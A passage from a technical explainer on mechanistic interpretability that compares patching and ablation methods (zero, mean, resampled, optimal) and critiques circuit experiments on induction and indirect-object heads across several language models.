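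Zhang and Nanda's main corruption had a similar limitation. GPT-2 does not attend to later tokens, so changing the second "John" cannot affect anything before it. The previous-token heads therefore have the same output at the word after the first "John" in both runs, and copying that output from one run to the other changes nothing. The circuit's two previous-token heads are absent from the results, and this design could not have detected them in that role.

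When Zhang and Nanda instead corrupted the first "John" and "Mary", the logit difference detected all three name movers and both negative name movers, but no other heads. This is probably because predicting "Mary" now requires restoring both the name movers' attention to the right position and the name at that position. Restoring an S-inhibition head may direct the name movers there, but the position now holds a random name, and copying it cannot raise the logit of "Mary".

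### Restoring a behaviour and breaking it

Patching clean outputs into a corrupted run shows which components are sufficient to restore a behaviour, while patching corrupted outputs into a clean run shows which are necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda use the example of a component C that depends on A and B to explain why the two methods can identify different components.

| | Restore A or B alone | Break A or B alone |
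|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | no effect | behaviour fails |
| C needs either A or B | behaviour returns | no effect |

If C needs both A and B, restoring A alone has no effect because B is still corrupted, so only breaking them one at a time reveals both. If either is enough for C, breaking A alone has no effect because B is still intact, so only restoring them one at a time reveals both. Patching C itself has an effect in both cases.

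In an imagined circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", a previous-token head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. On a corrupted prompt of random words, restoring the neuron's clean output restores "Prize", because that output already reflects the word the head copied on the clean prompt. Restoring only the head's clean output does not, because "Peace" is still missing.

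Restoring an induction head's clean output can recover the model's performance even while the previous-token head that feeds it remains corrupted. This would show that the induction head's output is useful, but not whether it normally depends on the previous-token head. Breaking the previous-token head on the clean prompt tests that dependence. In the names task, however, duplicate-token heads provide much the same signal as induction heads, so breaking one head may change little even if the model normally uses it.

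Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes to the prompt for finding components and broad changes for confirming a circuit. The test for confirming a circuit changes everything in the prompt that the circuit is supposed to handle, corrupts all heads outside the circuit, and checks whether the behaviour persists.

### When both names repeat

The circuit supposedly removes every repeated name and outputs the one that is left, so it should fail if both names repeat. *Interpretability in the Wild* tested this on the full model by adding a sentence about the indirect object, such as "Mary had a good day", before the sentence in which John gives something away. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model wrongly preferred "John" on 23.4% of prompts. In a control where the added sentence was about John instead, the logit difference was 3.64 and the error rate was only 0.4%. The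 drop therefore came from repeating "Mary" rather than from adding a sentence.

*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan et al., 2024) tested the circuit itself on similar prompts, using 200 per condition.

| Occurrences of "Mary" | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit with added connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.484 | 3.119 | |
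| 2 | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.621 |
| 3 | 1.227 | 3.174 | 0.974 |

The original circuit outperformed the model it was extracted from on prompts that its supposed algorithm cannot solve. On prompts with three occurrences of "Mary", the circuit's logit difference was more than two and a half times the model's.

Nainani and colleagues traced this to how the circuit was tested. The test sets everything outside the circuit to average values, and the circuit includes connections into the duplicate-token and induction heads only from the second "John". That was reasonable for the original prompts, where only "John" repeats. On the new prompts, "Mary" repeats too, but the ablation removes that signal. The name movers then receive only the signal that "John" repeats, which always leads them to the right answer.

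In the full model, induction heads 5.5 and 5.9 respond about equally to both repeated names, and S-inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention between the two names. In the isolated circuit, all three heads favour "John", and head 8.6 gives it more than twice as much attention as "Mary". Another induction head, 6.9, strongly favours "John" even in the full model, which may help explain why the model still usually gets the answer right.

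The researchers then restored the missing connections, 10 for the prompts with two occurrences of "Mary" and 20 for those with three. The expanded circuits used the same 26 heads and had 77% and 79% of the full model's logit difference. So the list of heads generalized well to new prompts, but the list of connections and the simple algorithm did not.

The model's choice between two repeated names depends partly on their order. The logit difference was 2.829 when the indirect object came first and 1.199 when the subject came first. Previous-token head 2.2 similarly attended about twice as much to whichever name came first, though Nainani and colleagues left the full explanation to later work.

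### Function induction in Gemma-2 9B

Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, used path patching on a task where copying an earlier token should not be enough. They gave Gemma-2 9B, a Google model with 42 layers, sums in which every answer was one too high. A shortened version of the two prompts is:

- base prompt: `1+1=2, 2+2=4, 3+3=`, with the answer 6,
- contrast prompt: `1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=`, with the answer 7.

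The contrast prompt corresponds to the clean prompt in earlier experiments because it elicits the behaviour of interest. Both prompts require the same sum, so patching between them should locate the extra step of adding one and leave out the components that do ordinary addition.

The score for a patch is the relative logit difference. Write $x_c$ for the contrast prompt, $x_b$ for the base prompt and $\ell'$ for a logit in the patched run:

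$$r = \frac{[\ell'_6(x_c) - \ell'_7(x_c)] - [\ell_6(x_c) - \ell_7(x_c)]}{[\ell_6(x_c) - \ell_7(x_c)] - [\ell_6(x_b) - \ell_7(x_b)]}$$

The numerator is how far the patch moves the model from 7 towards 6, and the denominator is the negative of the original gap between the two prompts. A patch with no effect scores 0, and one that fully restores ordinary addition scores −100%. In one evaluation, the preference for the ordinary answer was 7.17 points on the base prompt and −1.26 on the contrast prompt. A patch that raised −1.26 to 1 would score 2.26/−8.43, or −27%.

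Ye and colleagues searched for heads with 100 prompts of single-digit numbers, each with four worked examples, and kept the heads with effects larger than 2%. Six of them, mostly in later layers, attend from the last "=" to the answers in the examples. Their values receive input from other heads, which attend from each example's answer to the "=" just before it. This arrangement closely resembles an induction circuit, and the six heads attend where prefix matching requires, because the answers are the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of "=". But the useful part of their output is an instruction to add one, rather than a copy of the answer they attend to. Ye and colleagues call them function induction heads.

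With 16 examples, the model gave the off-by-one answer on 86% of prompts. Replacing the six heads' outputs with those from the base prompt cut this to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. The same replacement in six random heads had little effect. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because most random heads may have similar outputs on the two prompts, so replacing those outputs would change little. The perfect score on ordinary addition is better evidence against generic disruption, because a badly damaged model should not be able to add correctly. Zero and mean ablation gave the same result.

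Literal copying is a more serious rival explanation. Gemma-2 9B was more accurate when the correct answer also appeared among the examples, which suggests that copying contributed. To test what the heads write, the researchers added the heads' outputs to a prompt that requires only repeating a number, such as `2=2, 3=`. The combined output of the six heads and three weaker ones raised the logit of the next number, here 4, and the number it favoured changed with the digit in the prompt, which would not happen if the heads were copying one particular answer. Individually, head 39.7 promoted the next number, while head 32.1 promoted all larger digits.

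The circuit recovered 78.4% of the difference between the base and contrast prompts, so it was also incomplete. Adding six heads found in a further search raised the figure to 89%.

The same six heads mattered in base-8 addition, where some sums look the same as in base 10 and others need an adjustment. Gemma correctly adjusted the last digit in only 14 of the 100 sums that needed just that change, and made an unnecessary change in 7 of the 100 sums where the base-10 answer was already right. Ablating the six heads removed both the correct and the unnecessary adjustments, so the number of correct answers on the sums that needed no adjustment rose from 93 to 100.

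## Gemma-2-2B: when zero and mean ablation disagree

Ye and colleagues got the same result whether they replaced the outputs of their six heads in Gemma-2 9B with zeros, means or outputs from another prompt. An independent researcher got different results from zero and mean ablation in a small experiment on the related model Gemma-2-2B, posted on a forum in May 2026. One head seemed to drive an induction-like signal under zero ablation but not under mean ablation.

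### One head, two answers

The experiment measured a learned feature instead of a logit. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's internal vectors by adding up a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is a feature, and its activation is how much of it the sum contains. The researcher trained an autoencoder with about 16,000 features on the residual stream just after layer 12, then looked for features that were more active on 2,000 prompts of the form `A B ... A` than on matched control prompts. The top feature responds to the second occurrence of any recent word or phrase.

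To find its source, the researcher ablated the heads of layer 12 one at a time, first with zeros and then with each head's mean output over the same kind of prompt. The post lists the change in the feature's activation for four heads.

| Head | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 2 | about 0 | +14% |

The researcher had already drafted an account of head 3 as the source of the feature, but dropped it after seeing the second column. The post attributes the disagreement to zero ablation, which can have erratic effects because a head's output is never exactly zero during training. Zero and mean ablation agreed on head 6, with each lowering another feature, which responds to parallel phrasing, by about 30%.

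The author acknowledges that the experiments cover only one model, one layer and one autoencoder size, use only artificial prompts, and don't include replacing a head's output with its output on a different prompt. Two more training runs also produced a feature for repeated tokens, but the effect sizes come from a single run, and the author asks readers not to rely on them without replication.

This result cannot be due to later heads compensating for the loss of head 3, because the autoencoder reads the residual stream at the end of the same layer, and heads in one layer run in parallel. Only that layer's MLP and some normalisation steps come between head 3 and the autoencoder.

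### How a mean can hide a large contribution

The mean ablation is weaker evidence against head 3 than it looks. Suppose the feature's activation on prompt $x$ is $f(x) = g(x) + \langle w, h(x) \rangle$, where $h(x)$ is the head's output, $w$ is the direction the feature reads, and $g(x)$ comes from the rest of the model. Replacing $h(x)$ with its mean $\bar{h}$ over the same prompts gives an average activation of

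$$\mathbb{E}[g(x)] + \langle w, \bar{h} \rangle = \mathbb{E}[f(x)]$$

which is the average from before the ablation. If a head adds 4, 5 and 6 to the feature on three prompts, the mean adds 5 on each, and the total stays at 15. Zero ablation would remove all 15. The real path from head to feature isn't quite linear, so shifts of a few per cent are unsurprising, but a head that supplies most of a feature's activation could still show almost no effect.

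This assumes the mean comes from the same position as the output it replaces. Averaging over all positions would mix the second A with many positions where nothing repeats, and dilute anything head 3 writes only at a repeat. In that case, the small effect would be better evidence that head 3 does not signal repetition. The post's code inserts a stored mean for each head but does not show which positions were averaged, so the result remains ambiguous.

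Logit differences have the same problem if every prompt has the same answer. When the true token is always "Potter" and the control token is always "Smith", the head's mean output also promotes "Potter", so mean ablation preserves the head's average direct contribution. If the true token differs from prompt to prompt, the mean output no longer favours the correct token for each prompt.

### What each replacement removes

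A simple model of a head makes the differences easier to see. On a target prompt, let its output be

$$h(x) = b + r + c(x)$$

where $b$ is what the head writes on every prompt, $r$ is what it adds whenever a pattern repeats, and $c(x)$ identifies the token it copies and averages to zero over the prompts. On a control prompt without repetition, the output is $b + e(x)$, where $e(x)$ also averages to zero.

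| Replacement value | Formula | What it leaves | What it removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | nothing | $b$, $r$ and $c(x)$ |
| Mean over target prompts | $\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[h]$ | $b + r$ | $c(x)$ |
| Mean over control prompts | $\mathbb{E}_{\text{control}}[h]$ | $b$ | $r$ and $c(x)$ |
| Output on another target prompt | $h(x')$ | $b + r$, plus the wrong token | $c(x)$ |
| Output on a control prompt | $h(x')$ | $b$, plus unrelated content | $r$ and $c(x)$ |
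| Constant fitted on target prompts | $a^*$ | whatever constant harms predictions least | $c(x)$ |

All six remove $c(x)$, so any of them can test whether a head provides information about which token to copy. They differ in how they treat the constant parts. Mean ablation over target prompts cannot reveal a head that only signals repetition, because that signal is the same on every target prompt and so remains in the mean. Zero ablation removes the signal, but it also removes $b$, which later components may rely on.

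The Gemma feature responds to repetition of any token, so it should depend on $r$ and hardly at all on $c(x)$. If replacing head 3's output with its mean over control prompts again reduced the feature by roughly 57%, head 3 would be supplying a repetition signal. If the feature barely changed, the fall under zero ablation would have come from losing $b$. The researcher used matched control prompts to select the feature but did not compute the mean over them.

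Mean ablation also depends on which positions are averaged together. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) used prompts of different lengths. They computed a separate mean for each position up to the length of the shortest prompt and pooled all later positions. Without pooling, the mean at the last position of the longest prompt would come from that prompt alone, so the ablation would remove nothing. They did not ablate the start-of-text position, because its output is the same for every prompt.

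Replacing a component's output with its output from another prompt, as causal scrubbing does, can add misleading information. If the other prompt repeats `X Y ... X`, an induction head's output promotes Y. That takes probability away from B, even though the ablation was only meant to remove information. The logit difference between B and D is less affected, since Y is neither of them. The effect also varies with the prompt chosen, so *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) used 15 replacement prompts for each ablation.

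Papers also use the same label for different operations. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of how language models recover from corrupted inputs, calls its method mean ablation, but it replaces a head's attention pattern with equal attention to the current and all earlier positions. This averages over positions in one prompt instead of over prompts. On `A B C D E F A`, an induction head ablated this way would give B and D a seventh of its attention each. It could no longer favour B over D, but it would still pass on information about which tokens the prompt contains.

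### Control-prompt means in masked diffusion models

In *Induction in Both Directions*, Catruna and Radoi (2026) studied masked diffusion models, which fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text using the context on both sides. Each test sequence contained 256 random tokens followed by a copy, with some tokens hidden. The induction score was the log-probability of the correct token minus its log-probability in a non-repeated sequence with the same positions hidden. To ablate a head, they replaced its output at each position with its mean output at that position over non-repeated control prompts.

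Six attention-only models with two or three layers each had a first-layer head that attends to the token before the hidden one and another that attends to the token after it. The models' induction scores were between 3.5 and 4.7 nats when the copied answer was earlier in the text. Ablating the previous-token head lowered the score by 2.1 to 3.3 nats, and ablating the next-token head lowered it by 1.6 to 3.3. Most other first-layer heads had much smaller effects. In every model the two reductions add up to more than the score itself because each ablation disrupts the same copying step, so the effects of separate ablations cannot be treated as shares of a total.

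The choice of mean probably made little difference for these two heads, though. A previous-token head copies the previous token whether or not the text repeats, so its target and control means should be almost identical. The choice matters more for the second-layer induction heads, which find a match only when the text repeats. For those heads, the published table lists attention to the answer but not the effect of ablation.

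Another test by Catruna and Radoi is strong evidence against generic disruption. They built prompts in which the token to the left of the gap matched one earlier passage and the token to the right matched another, and the two passages supported different answers. The intact models gave the two answers nearly equal probability. Ablating the previous-token head shifted the prediction towards the answer supported by the right-hand match, and ablating the next-token head shifted it towards the other answer. General damage would not explain these opposite shifts.

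### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson observe that an ablation can harm a prediction in two ways. Deletion removes information that the component supplied, and only this harm reflects what the component contributed. Spoofing inserts misleading information, so the model treats the prompt as a different one or ends up with an incoherent mix of signals.

They illustrate this with a model that must distinguish two inputs using only one component. If ablation removes the component's information, a well-calibrated model assigns each answer a probability of one half, for a loss of 0.69. If the ablation instead inserts the component's output from the other input, the model assigns probability 1 to the wrong answer, and the loss is infinite.

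To keep spoofing low, Li and Janson replace the component's output with the constant that does the least harm:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathcal{L}(M(x; a),\, M(x))\big]$$

Here $M(x)$ is the intact model's prediction, $M(x; a)$ is its prediction with the component set to $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the distance between them. No replacement chosen independently of the prompt can give a lower average $\mathcal{L}$ than the best constant. This includes random replacements, because their expected $\mathcal{L}$ is an average over constants, which cannot be lower than the value for the best one.

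There is no formula for $a^*$, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses a similar method for up to 1,000 steps, stopping early if the loss on held-out prompts no longer improves. *MIB* fits the constants before searching for a circuit, whereas Li and Janson fit them during the search, noting that the best constants depend on which other components are missing.

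They compared the methods on the indirect object identification task in GPT-2 small, ablating each of the model's 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers separately. The loss gap is how far ablation moved the predictions from those of the intact model. A paired prompt is the same sentence with three unrelated names. The last column shows how closely each method's ranking of the components matches the ranking from paired prompts.

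| Replacement value | Mean loss gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median) | Rank correlation with paired prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean over task prompts | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Another task prompt | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean over prompts with unrelated names | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Paired prompt | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

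The Gemma post misreads this paper as finding that the three common methods disagree by a factor of 3 to 10. The average gaps for zero, mean and resampled outputs differ by a factor of at most 1.4. The large factors, about 3 to 9 for the median component, are between each of these methods and optimal ablation. However, zero ablation ranks the components quite differently, so a researcher who used it to choose heads could end up with a different list.

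The replacement value also affected how good the published circuit for this task looked. With optimal ablation outside the circuit, the best circuit of the same size had a loss gap only 29% lower than the published circuit's. With the other methods, Li and Janson found circuits with fewer connections whose gaps were 84% to 85% lower. They take this as evidence that spoofing made the published circuit look worse than it was, which is plausible because researchers had carefully traced that circuit by hand.

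But a small gap under optimal ablation does not show that the intact model ignores a component. Li and Janson acknowledge that a well-chosen constant may activate a mechanism the model did not previously use for the task. In an induction test, if every prompt in the fitting data contains a repeat, the constant can contain a permanent "repetition is happening" signal, just as a target-prompt mean can. Fitting the constant on a mixture of repeated and non-repeated prompts would prevent this, because no single constant could give the correct signal for both.

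### Self-repair

Ablation can also make a head look less important than it was in the intact model, because later components compensate for its loss. This is called self-repair. In GPT-2 small, for example, backup name mover heads take over when researchers ablate the usual ones.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

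where DE is the head's direct effect, the amount its output adds to the correct token's logit without passing through other components. If a head adds 0.5 directly and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of one whole layer at a time in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts. Later components restored about 70% of the lost logit in the middle layers, where the effect was strongest. Sometimes a later attention layer increased its contribution. Some later MLP layers that normally lowered the logit of the most likely token lowered it less once the replaced attention layer no longer raised it. Earlier researchers had suspected that this compensation came from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network, but this model was trained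 without it.

Rushing and Nanda showed that self-repair also occurs after ablating single heads, on ordinary text and in models from several families. The amount of self-repair varied widely between heads and between tokens for the same head, and in some cases the correct token's logit rose after the ablation.

Some of the compensation comes from the final normalisation, not from a backup component. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream smaller, which enlarges the remaining logits. If $S$ and $S'$ are the scale factors before and after the ablation, and no later component changes,

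$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose the correct logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit changes by $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$, so a 2% change in scale hides more than half of the head's contribution. The same formula applies to a logit difference, apart from a small constant. If the logit difference is 5 and the head contributes 0.5 to it, the difference falls by 0.41. Logit differences are usually much smaller than the logits of likely tokens, so this kind of repair distorts them less.

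Rushing and Nanda attribute about 30% to normalisation, but they call the figure a rough indication and describe it in one place as a share of self-repair and in another as a share of the head's direct effect. The effect of normalisation also depends on the replacement value. For one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, they examined the 2% of tokens on which it contributed most. The remaining logits grew on 91% of these tokens when they resampled the head's output, on 99% when they replaced it with its mean, and on all of them when they replaced it with zero. They recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation fixed. Catruna and Radoi avoided the problem by converting their models to use a fixed scale before tracing the circuit.

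Induction heads may be an exception. Rushing and Nanda say that previous-token heads and induction heads do not seem to self-repair, though they call this evidence anecdotal. Ablating one induction head can still have little effect if others already do the same thing, as in the two-layer model of Singh and colleagues. The other induction heads in that model cannot have changed in response to the ablation, because they run in parallel with the ablated head.

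### Measuring a head that others can replace

Ablating heads as a group can reveal contributions that single ablations miss. Suppose head A adds 2 points to the logit difference, and head B adds nothing unless A is ablated, in which case it adds 1.4. Ablating A alone lowers the logit difference by 0.6 and ablating B alone doesn't change it, but ablating both lowers it by 2. The joint effect exceeds the sum of the separate effects by 1.4 points, and this gap measures how much one head can compensate for the loss of the other. This works only if the group includes the relevant backup heads, which may not look like induction heads in the intact model.

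A second check is to measure a head's direct contribution to the logit difference in the intact run. Nothing has been ablated for other components to compensate for, so this would show A's full 2 points. But it misses heads that work through other heads, such as previous-token heads. It can also overstate a head's importance, because later MLP layers may cancel part of what the head adds.

A large direct contribution with a small ablation effect suggests compensation or cancellation, and ablating the later components along with the head can help distinguish the two. If the aim is only to find the important heads, partial self-repair is often tolerable. Heimersheim and Nanda note that even the 30% of the effect that remains after a typical backup can be large. However, heads near the threshold for inclusion are more likely to be misclassified.

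Ablating a larger group also does more generic damage, so the comparison group outside the circuit should be the same size and get the same kind of replacement value.

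## Candidate circuits against matched heads, from 51 million to 7 billion parameters

Even when a comparison group has as many heads as the candidate circuit, ablating it may do less harm because its heads sit in less sensitive layers, write smaller outputs or attend more diffusely. Four papers from 2026 used different comparison groups. Of these, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) covered the widest range of models, from 51 million to 7 billion parameters.

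### Xu's screen and its controls

Most of Xu's tests use 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens. Each contains a random pair A B surrounded by filler and ends in a second A, so B is the correct continuation. For every head, Xu compares the attention that the final A pays to B with the attention it pays elsewhere:

$$s_h = \frac{\text{attention to B}}{\text{typical attention to another position}}$$

Heads that score at least 50 form the candidate induction circuit. Xu's published formula sets the denominator to an equal share of attention, $1/(T-k)$ for $T$ tokens and $k$ target positions. With 256 tokens and one target, the score could not exceed 255. But Xu reports a score of 98 million for one previous-token head, so the denominator must be the attention measured at other positions. If it is the average over all of those positions, a head reaches 50 by putting about 16% of its attention on the target.

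The screen measures only attention, so Xu follows it with three ablations:

1. Set the outputs of all the candidate heads to zero and count how often the model still ranks B first.
2. Do the same to other heads, taking the same number from each of the same layers.
3. Do the same to every head in those layers.

Ablating the matched heads tests whether any group of the same size in the same layers would matter as much as the candidate heads. Ablating whole layers shows the most that their attention heads could contribute, but it adds little information if ablating the candidate heads alone reduces accuracy to zero, since accuracy can't fall further.

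The threshold of 50 comes from Pythia-410M, where ablating the 11 heads above it lowered accuracy from 3.7% to 0%. Because that result helped to set the threshold, it doesn't test it independently. The same threshold is slightly too strict in Pythia-1B, where ablating the three heads above 50 leaves 0.25% accuracy. Reaching zero requires ablating the 11 heads above 10.

Xu also ranks heads without reference to any task, by estimating how many independent directions a head's output takes across prompts and summing the estimates over training. Only 3 of the 11 induction heads in Pythia-410M ranked in the top 30. So in larger models, Xu finds the circuit with the attention screen, not with this ranking.

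### Equal damage to ordinary text

The smallest model, with 51 million parameters, learned from simple stories into which Xu had inserted a retrieval task. A sentence gives a secret code, some text follows, and the model has to repeat the code when asked. Xu picked four of the 16 heads in the first layer because their outputs came to vary in many more independent directions as the model learned the task. This selection used no task labels.

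| First-layer heads ablated | Accuracy on the task | Loss on stories |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 1.706 |
| Four candidates | 15.1% | 1.823 |
| Four matched heads | 84.7% | 1.802 |
| All 16 | 12.9% | 3.963 |

Ablating either group of four heads raised the model's loss on stories by a similar amount (0.117 and 0.096), but only ablating the candidates harmed retrieval. This is better evidence against generic disruption than matching by layer alone, because the control ablation was about as damaging in general.

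However, these are probably not induction heads in the mechanistic sense, because no previous-token head can feed a head in the first layer. The codes come from a fixed list of 512, so the heads may find the code just by recognising a token from it.

In a second copy of the model, trained from a different random start, Xu's method selected four heads in the last two layers. Ablating them cut accuracy from 52.6% to 27.3%, while ablating random heads from those layers left it at 51.8%. Ablating the four first-layer heads that had mattered in the other copy cut it to 25.1%, and Xu concludes that both copies use those four heads. But there is no obvious reason why heads with the same number would do the same job in separately trained models. The random heads also came only from the last two layers, so they are the wrong control for first-layer heads. Ablating any four heads in the first layer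 might have reduced accuracy as much.

### Induction from 124 million to 7 billion parameters

In a GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters, ablating six candidate heads lowered accuracy on the A B prompts from 16.1% to 0.85%. Ablating matched heads instead lowered it to 10.6%, a drop about a third as large. Three of the six candidates were induction heads, and ablating any one of them alone lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points. The other three were previous-token heads, and ablating any one of those lowered it by at most 1 point.

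The three largest models are Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. OLMoE has 7 billion parameters but uses only about 1 billion for each token. In these models, Xu also screened separately for previous-token heads, with a threshold of 100, and tested whether ablating them removes induction too.

| Model | Intact | Induction heads ablated | Previous-token heads ablated | Matched heads ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
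| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 0.25% (3 heads) | 0.00% (8 heads) | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.05% (3 heads) | 0.00% (9 heads) | 2.20% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 0.00% (4 heads) | 0.30% (8 heads) | 1.30% |

An induction circuit should fail without its previous-token heads, even though those heads do not copy B themselves. The results fit that prediction, most clearly in Pythia 1B, where the two screens selected entirely different heads.

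Xu gives the same three matched-head figures for both tests, although the tests removed different numbers of heads from different layers. All three figures are unlikely to match exactly by chance, so the previous-token results may have no matched control of their own. Removing eight or nine heads could do considerably more generic damage than removing three.

The starting accuracies are also very low. In OLMo 1B, 1.00% is 20 correct answers out of 2,000. The previous-token ablation reduced them to none, and the matched ablation raised them to 44. Guessing at random among the roughly 9,900 tokens used for B would average less than one correct answer, so OLMo must be using the repetition somehow. But it already answered 99% of the prompts incorrectly, and accuracy cannot show any further harm on those. Accuracy also would not change if an induction head moved B from rank 5,000 to rank 2. One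 likely reason accuracy is so low is that only a single token repeats, while Oskin found that heads respond more strongly to longer matches.

In OLMoE, the matched heads removed 3.5 of the 4.8 points. Xu suggests that those layers contain many other heads involved in induction. In that case, the control group includes part of the circuit and the comparison is too strict. Those layers may also simply be sensitive to damage, and accuracy on these prompts can't distinguish between these explanations.

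In Xu's tests on natural text from a web corpus, ablating OLMoE's four induction heads lowered the logit of the true token 13.5 times as much as ablating matched heads. The effect on accuracy was 7.5 times as large, compared with only 1.4 times on the artificial prompts. If the layers were just fragile, ablating the matched heads should have caused more of the damage on natural text too.

But Xu reports these effects only as ratios, which don't show how large the effects were. Falls of 0.27 and 0.02 would give a ratio of 13.5, and so would falls of 2.7 and 0.2. The test also covers every position where the next token has occurred earlier in the passage, even if the current token did not precede it there, so a general copying head would do well on this test. In Pythia-410M, ablating the induction heads also made predictions worse at such positions.

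### Random edges that carry less attention

Manvi and Tajreen (2026), in *Attention as a Routing Graph*, ablated single edges instead of whole heads, where an edge is one head's attention from one position to an earlier one. They scored each edge by its attention weight times the length of the value vector it carries, took the 15 highest-scoring edges into the last position, and repeated this for the positions those edges came from, up to four steps back. To ablate an edge, they set its attention weight to zero and rescaled the head's other weights so they again summed to one.

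In GPT-2 small, the method kept 71 edges per prompt on average. Ablating them lowered the logit of the true token by 4.42 over 100 induction prompts, compared with 0.09 for random sets of the same number of edges. The drop was 1.51 for the chosen edges and 0.00 for random ones in GPT-2 medium, and 2.27 and 0.03 in Pythia-410M. On 19 of the 100 prompts in GPT-2 medium, ablating the chosen edges lowered the logit no more than ablating random ones.

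The method selects edges partly because they carry a lot of attention, while the random edges are drawn uniformly. Removing an edge that carries 80% of a head's attention multiplies the remaining weights by five, so the head now reads mostly from tokens it had nearly ignored. Removing an edge with 1% of the attention multiplies the others by only 1.01. Although the two groups have the same number of edges, removing them disturbs the heads by very different amounts. Manvi and Tajreen concede that this explains part of the gap and that they have not measured how much. A fairer control would pair each chosen edge with another of similar score.

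Using the raw logit of the true token is another weakness, because that logit would also fall if the ablation lowered every logit equally or only removed general copying. One of the example prompts, "The cat sat. The cat", has no other verb to compare with "sat". In a prompt such as "The cat sat. The dog ran. The cat", subtracting the logit of "ran" from that of "sat" would cancel both effects.

For the indirect object identification task, Manvi and Tajreen used the logit difference between the two names. In GPT-2 small, it fell by 5.30 when they ablated the chosen edges and by 0.13 when they ablated random ones. A uniform change in the logits cannot explain that result, although the difference in attention could still explain part of it.

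### A closer match in Qwen2.5-7B

Erramilli (2026), in *ObserverBench*, matched the controls much more carefully. The prompts contain three pairs, such as "A red, B blue, C green", and later repeat one of the letters. If B returns, the true token is "blue" and the control tokens are "red" and "green". The measure is

$$M = \ell_{\text{blue}} - \log \frac{e^{\ell_{\text{red}}} + e^{\ell_{\text{green}}}}{2}$$

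which is a logit difference against the average of the two alternatives, taken before the logarithm. All three colours occur in the prompt, so the effect of general copying cancels out.

Erramilli ranked Qwen's 784 heads by attention to the true token relative to the other two, then ablated each of the top 32 separately on new prompts. Eight heads from six layers passed. Erramilli paired each with a control head from the same layer that showed little induction-like attention, and also considered the size of the head's output when choosing the control.

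The control head also had to come from the same key-value group as the candidate. In Qwen, several heads share one set of keys and values but differ in their queries and in how their outputs enter the residual stream. If ablating the candidate does more harm than ablating another head in its group, the difference must come from which positions the candidate attends to or how its output enters the residual stream.

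On 256 prompts that were not used to choose the heads, replacing the eight candidates with their mean outputs lowered $M$ by 3.454, while doing the same to the controls lowered it by 0.170. These changes divide the odds favoring the true token by about 32 and 1.2, respectively. Zero ablation lowered $M$ by 4.080 for the candidates and 0.528 for the controls. The drop for the controls was about three times as large as with mean ablation, but the gap between candidates and controls was similar.

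The fresh prompts protect against a common selection error. Picking the heads with the largest effects on one set of prompts favors heads that look important partly by luck. Their effects should shrink on new prompts, so only the new measurement is a fair estimate.

Erramilli tested only prompts on which Qwen already preferred the true token by a clear margin, about 85% of those generated. Qwen ranked the true token first in its whole vocabulary on 24.45% of unfiltered prompts. The result therefore concerns how Qwen chooses among three candidates on prompts where it already favors the right one. The experiment also had only one control group, so it can't show how much the effect would vary between equally well matched groups.

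### One head against 24 random heads

To measure that variation, a researcher has to ablate many control groups and see where the candidate falls among them. *Reading Without a Reader* (Saldaña Ulloa, 2026) does this for single heads in eight models. In each model, the test zeroes the output of the head with the highest induction score and compares the resulting change in a copying score with the changes from 24 random heads. The $z$ value is how many standard deviations the candidate's change lies from the random heads' mean.

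| Model | Effect of the top induction head | $z$ |
|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | 0.097 | −0.09 |
| GPT-2 small | −0.056 | −1.50 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.009 | 0.08 |
| OPT-125M | 0.466 | 9.57 |
| OPT-350M | 0.039 | 0.48 |
| Pythia-70M | 1.413 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-160M | 1.652 | 4.25 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.094 | 2.07 |

All eight heads had induction scores of at least 0.869, but the effect of ablation stood out clearly in only three models. In the three GPT-2 models it was negligible or slightly in the wrong direction. GPT-2's induction heads may still contribute, because other heads could compensate for the ablated one, as in the model of Singh and colleagues.

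The two extremes in the Pythia family show why both columns are necessary. The top head in Pythia-70M had an effect 15 times as large as the one in Pythia-410M but did not stand out, so random heads in the smaller model must also have had large and varied effects. In Pythia-410M, the top head's effect stood out even though it was tiny compared with the model's full copying score of about 12.4.

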